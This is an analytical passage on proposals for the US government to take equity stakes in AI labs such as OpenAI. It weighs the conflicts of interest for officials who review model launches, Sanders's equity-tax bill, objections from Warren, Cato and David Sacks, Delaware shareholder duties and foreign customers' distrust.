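If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would profit from launches that its officials review. If approving a model added $10 billion to the company's value, a 5% stake would gain $500 million and a 50% stake would gain $5 billion. Officials might approve a risky model too quickly, or delay a competitor's model that would take business from OpenAI. Altman's plan for equal contributions would reduce favouritism among the large labs, but the government would still have a reason to protect them from new competitors.

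A 5% stake is too small to make officials much more careful about secrecy, and for the same reason it should rarely persuade them to approve a dangerous launch. Political pride might influence them more than the money, particularly since Intel's shares rose nearly 400% in the year after the government invested. The risk of officials approving a dangerous launch would be greater under Sanders's bill, because its $7 trillion fund would be about as large as a year of federal spending, and they could hardly ignore how a launch would affect share prices.

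Senator Elizabeth Warren fears that the government would also relax safety rules and rescue a failing lab to protect its investment, according to Quartz. Sanders's bill would forbid using the fund's money for a rescue, but Congress could still fund one from elsewhere. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, the Cato Institute's Tad DeHaven objects more broadly. He doubts that a government that taxes, investigates and buys from AI companies can be a neutral regulator of those it partly owns. A separate fund without voting rights would reduce this problem, though the president would still oversee both the people reviewing models and the people hoping for dividends.

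Under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, a shareholder that controls a company generally owes duties to the other shareholders. If the state used its control to withhold a product for an intelligence agency, they could argue that it had lost them money for its own benefit. Sanders's bill would remove much of this protection when the fund's representatives pursued the commission's goals. A 5% shareholder would normally owe no such duties because it would not control the company. But officials who saw models early would know things that other investors did not, so the government would need to keep them out of any decision to buy or sell the shares.

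David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects mainly to the concentration of power. Ma quotes his warning that nationalising AI would accelerate "corporate-government fusion". He thinks a government that owned and controlled the technology could use it to watch people and shape what they read. A small non-voting stake would give officials little of that control. His argument is stronger against Sanders's bill, which would give one commission half the votes in every large AI company, although no more than four of its seven members could belong to the same party.

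Foreign customers might distrust a lab that the US government partly owned. Quartz compares the problem to American suspicion of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, whose customers could not be sure it was independent of Beijing. A German bank would likewise struggle to check whether Washington had used its stake to ask a lab for customer data. The June order had already shown foreigners that Washington could cut them off without owning shares, so a 5% stake might do little extra damage. But the lab would permanently lose the revenue from any customers who did leave, and the stake would barely reduce the chance of another secrecy order.
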